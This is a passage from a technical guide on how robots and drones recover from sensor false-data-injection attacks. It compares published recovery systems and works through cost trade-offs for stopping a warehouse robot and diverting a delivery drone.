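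If the data do not show whether a sensor is under attack, the robot can move to find out. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes software that continually updates the probability that each sensor is under attack. When the probabilities are unclear, the software chooses a movement that would make the sensors disagree as much as possible, then switches off the suspect sensors. For example, a parked robot cannot use GNSS to check its compass, but if it drives forward a few meters, the direction of its GNSS track will show whether the compass was right. This would be easy for a ground robot in an empty yard but riskier for a drone near a building.

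Estimating from a model means calculating where the robot should be from its last good position and the commands sent to its motors. Some recovery systems replace the readings from all the sensors with these estimates as soon as an alarm sounds, even if only one sensor is giving false readings. Dash and colleagues tried such a system on a drone whose GPS and accelerometer were giving false readings. Without any live height data, the drone climbed to 18 meters instead of 10, and later landed 15 meters from its destination. In a similar flight, DeLorean replaced only the readings from those two sensors, and the drone strayed no more than 1.5 meters during takeoff and landed at its destination.

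The response must also suit the robot's posture. Sabouri points out that a recovery movement that works when all of a legged robot's feet are on the ground may be impossible in mid-stride. The robot's software needs a different response for each part of the step, and the robot may have to finish the step before stopping.

### Recovery systems tested on real vehicles

An ordinary controller compares where the robot should be with where it seems to be, and corrects the difference. This works against wind. But Dash and Pattabiraman explain in a tutorial on their group's work at the University of British Columbia that, under attack, the controller overcorrects for an error that does not exist. Their first recovery system, PID-Piper, therefore added a second controller that had learned from past flights which commands are normal. When the two controllers disagree too much, the second takes over.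 In later simulations, PID-Piper completed every mission when one type of sensor gave false readings and only 20 percent when two types did, and it always crashed with three or more.

DeLorean was designed to defend against attacks on several sensors at once. It stores the vehicle's recent positions and movements for 15 to 18.5 seconds, long enough to include data from before a slow attack began. After diagnosing which sensors are under attack, it reconstructs their values from this history and keeps using the other sensors.

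Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) present the group's next system in *SpecGuard*. They had noticed that a drone could survive an attack and still leave its permitted area or fly too low. They trained SpecGuard's controller by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it more the better it kept to rules such as minimum height and distance from obstacles. The controller takes over only when a detector raises an alarm.

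| | DeLorean | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles | Three drones and a rover | One drone and a rover |
| Types of sensor attacked at once | One to five | One |
| What counts as success | Ending within 10 meters of the destination, without a crash or stall | Ending within 5 meters of the target, without a crash or stall |
| Success rate | 92.5 percent on average, 80 percent with all five types | 90 percent for the drone, 100 percent for the rover |
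| Crashes | None | None |
| Extra processor time | 5.5 to 9.2 percent | 15.3 percent for the drone, 13.7 percent for the rover |

Both evaluations count a stall as a failure, so their results apply directly to forced stops. The results are encouraging, but the tests were small. SpecGuard's two vehicles ran 20 missions each, lasting one to three minutes. The drone failed two of its 20, so its true failure rate could be as high as 28 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The DeLorean researchers had no equipment for physical interference, so they added errors to the sensor readings in software.

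The definition of success matters even more than the number of missions. DeLorean succeeded in 94 percent of missions in its developers' original simulations, which had no obstacles. When they tested it again for the SpecGuard paper, the vehicle also had to avoid collisions and follow its other rules, and DeLorean succeeded in about 46 percent of missions. Most of the failed recoveries in these missions ended in a collision. SpecGuard recovered in 92 percent of them, but its developers had trained it for exactly that kind of test. A buyer should ask for results from missions with the same obstacles and limits as the planned route.

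Battery use may be a bigger drawback than processor time. Dash and colleagues estimate that DeLorean uses 14.4 to 22 percent more battery power during an attack, because the motors work harder and the flight takes longer. If a flight normally used 80 percent of the battery, a 22 percent increase would bring that to almost 98 percent.

The SpecGuard experiments also test a theoretical result. Fawzi and colleagues proved that in simple, noise-free systems, a robot that can recover its true state can use any standard controller. But when Dash and colleagues used the reconstructed sensor values with the drone's original controller, only 45.8 percent of simulated recoveries succeeded, because the reconstruction was not exact and the controller overreacted to the remaining error.

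More recently, *ARMOR* (2025) reports broadly similar results, with an average success rate of 88 percent and no crashes for a learned drone controller under five kinds of attack. But these systems mainly protect position and motion sensors. Dash and Pattabiraman list cameras and lidar as future work, so the results provide little evidence about a sidewalk robot that depends on both.

A recovery system also needs somewhere to send the robot. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, note that planners usually have to enter safe places before the flight, and that such a place may be crowded when the drone arrives. They propose an AI model that uses the camera image to rank possible landing places and decide when to ask a human operator. In their example, the model must choose an empty building over a crowded one.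 They had not yet evaluated the complete system, and they want a separate program to check that each chosen place is safe and within reach. That check is essential because someone could also try to mislead the AI model.

### Choosing for a warehouse robot and a delivery drone

A warehouse robot and a delivery drone should respond differently to the same alarm. Suppose that one alarm in 100 is genuine and that a robot that continues with its remaining sensors fails in 10 percent of genuine attacks. These figures and the costs below are assumptions, which operators should replace with their own.

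The warehouse robot's time is worth $30 an hour. If it stops, checks its sensors for two minutes and restarts by itself, each alarm costs $1. If it carries on and fails, it hits a rack and causes $5,000 of damage. Carrying on therefore costs an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $5 per alarm. Stopping is cheaper and also safer for anyone in the aisle.

That changes if a worker has to come to restart the robot. If the restart takes 20 minutes and the worker's time also costs $30 an hour, each stop costs $20. The operator should then make the restart faster rather than let the robot carry on, because the $5 leaves out the risk of injury. At three false alarms a shift, the automatic check would save $57 per robot. The cost also depends on where the robot stops. If ten other robots have to wait behind it, even a two-minute stop costs $11. In that case, a robot that can still detect obstacles might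 do better to creep to the next passing bay before it stops.

For the drone, suppose a fifth of the route runs over water, roads or other places where landing would destroy it. The drone costs $5,000, and collecting it from anywhere else costs $50. Landing on the spot costs an average of 0.2 × $5,000 + 0.8 × $50 = $1,040 per alarm, even though 99 of 100 alarms are false. Flying to a prepared landing site with the remaining sensors costs $55, which includes $50 for the pickup and $5 for the risk of losing the drone.

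Even if every alarm is genuine, diverting to the prepared site remains the better choice as long as fewer than about 20 percent of diversions end in a crash. Over an empty field, the drone can still land. Dash and colleagues give another reason not to land automatically: the attacker may capture the drone.

The landing sites have to be close enough to reach without GNSS. As calculated earlier, a drone that relies on its inertial sensors alone may have only about 63 seconds before its position is off by 20 meters. If it needs 20 seconds to descend, it can fly for 43 seconds first, covering 645 meters at 15 meters a second. The operator should prepare a site within about 600 meters of every point on the route, with at least 20 meters of clear ground in every direction. If the drone can also navigate by camera, it may not need to divert.

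These plans require working gyroscopes. Without them, the drone has a fraction of a second to react, too little time to fly anywhere or call a person. It should switch to a gyroscope of a different model. If that fails, the last resort is a parachute, which ArduPilot can release automatically when it detects free fall, according to Kim and colleagues. The warehouse robot can stop if its gyroscopes fail, since it will not fall over.

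| Problem | Warehouse robot | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| One position sensor disagrees with two independent ones | Drop it, slow down and tell the operator | Drop it, carry on and tell the operator |
| Two position sensors disagree and there is no third | Stop and run the automatic check | Fly to a prepared site by a route that is safe for both positions |
| No usable position | Stop | Estimate the position from the inertial sensors and land at the nearest prepared site |
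| False gyroscope readings | Stop | Switch to a different model, or release the parachute if the drone falls |
| The automatic check fails | Call a worker | Stay on the ground and call a worker |

The operator should then repeat the sensor tests with the chosen defense switched on and record the same four measurements. The operator should also run the robot for a day of normal work without interference, preferably a windy day for the drone, and count how often the defense interrupts the job.
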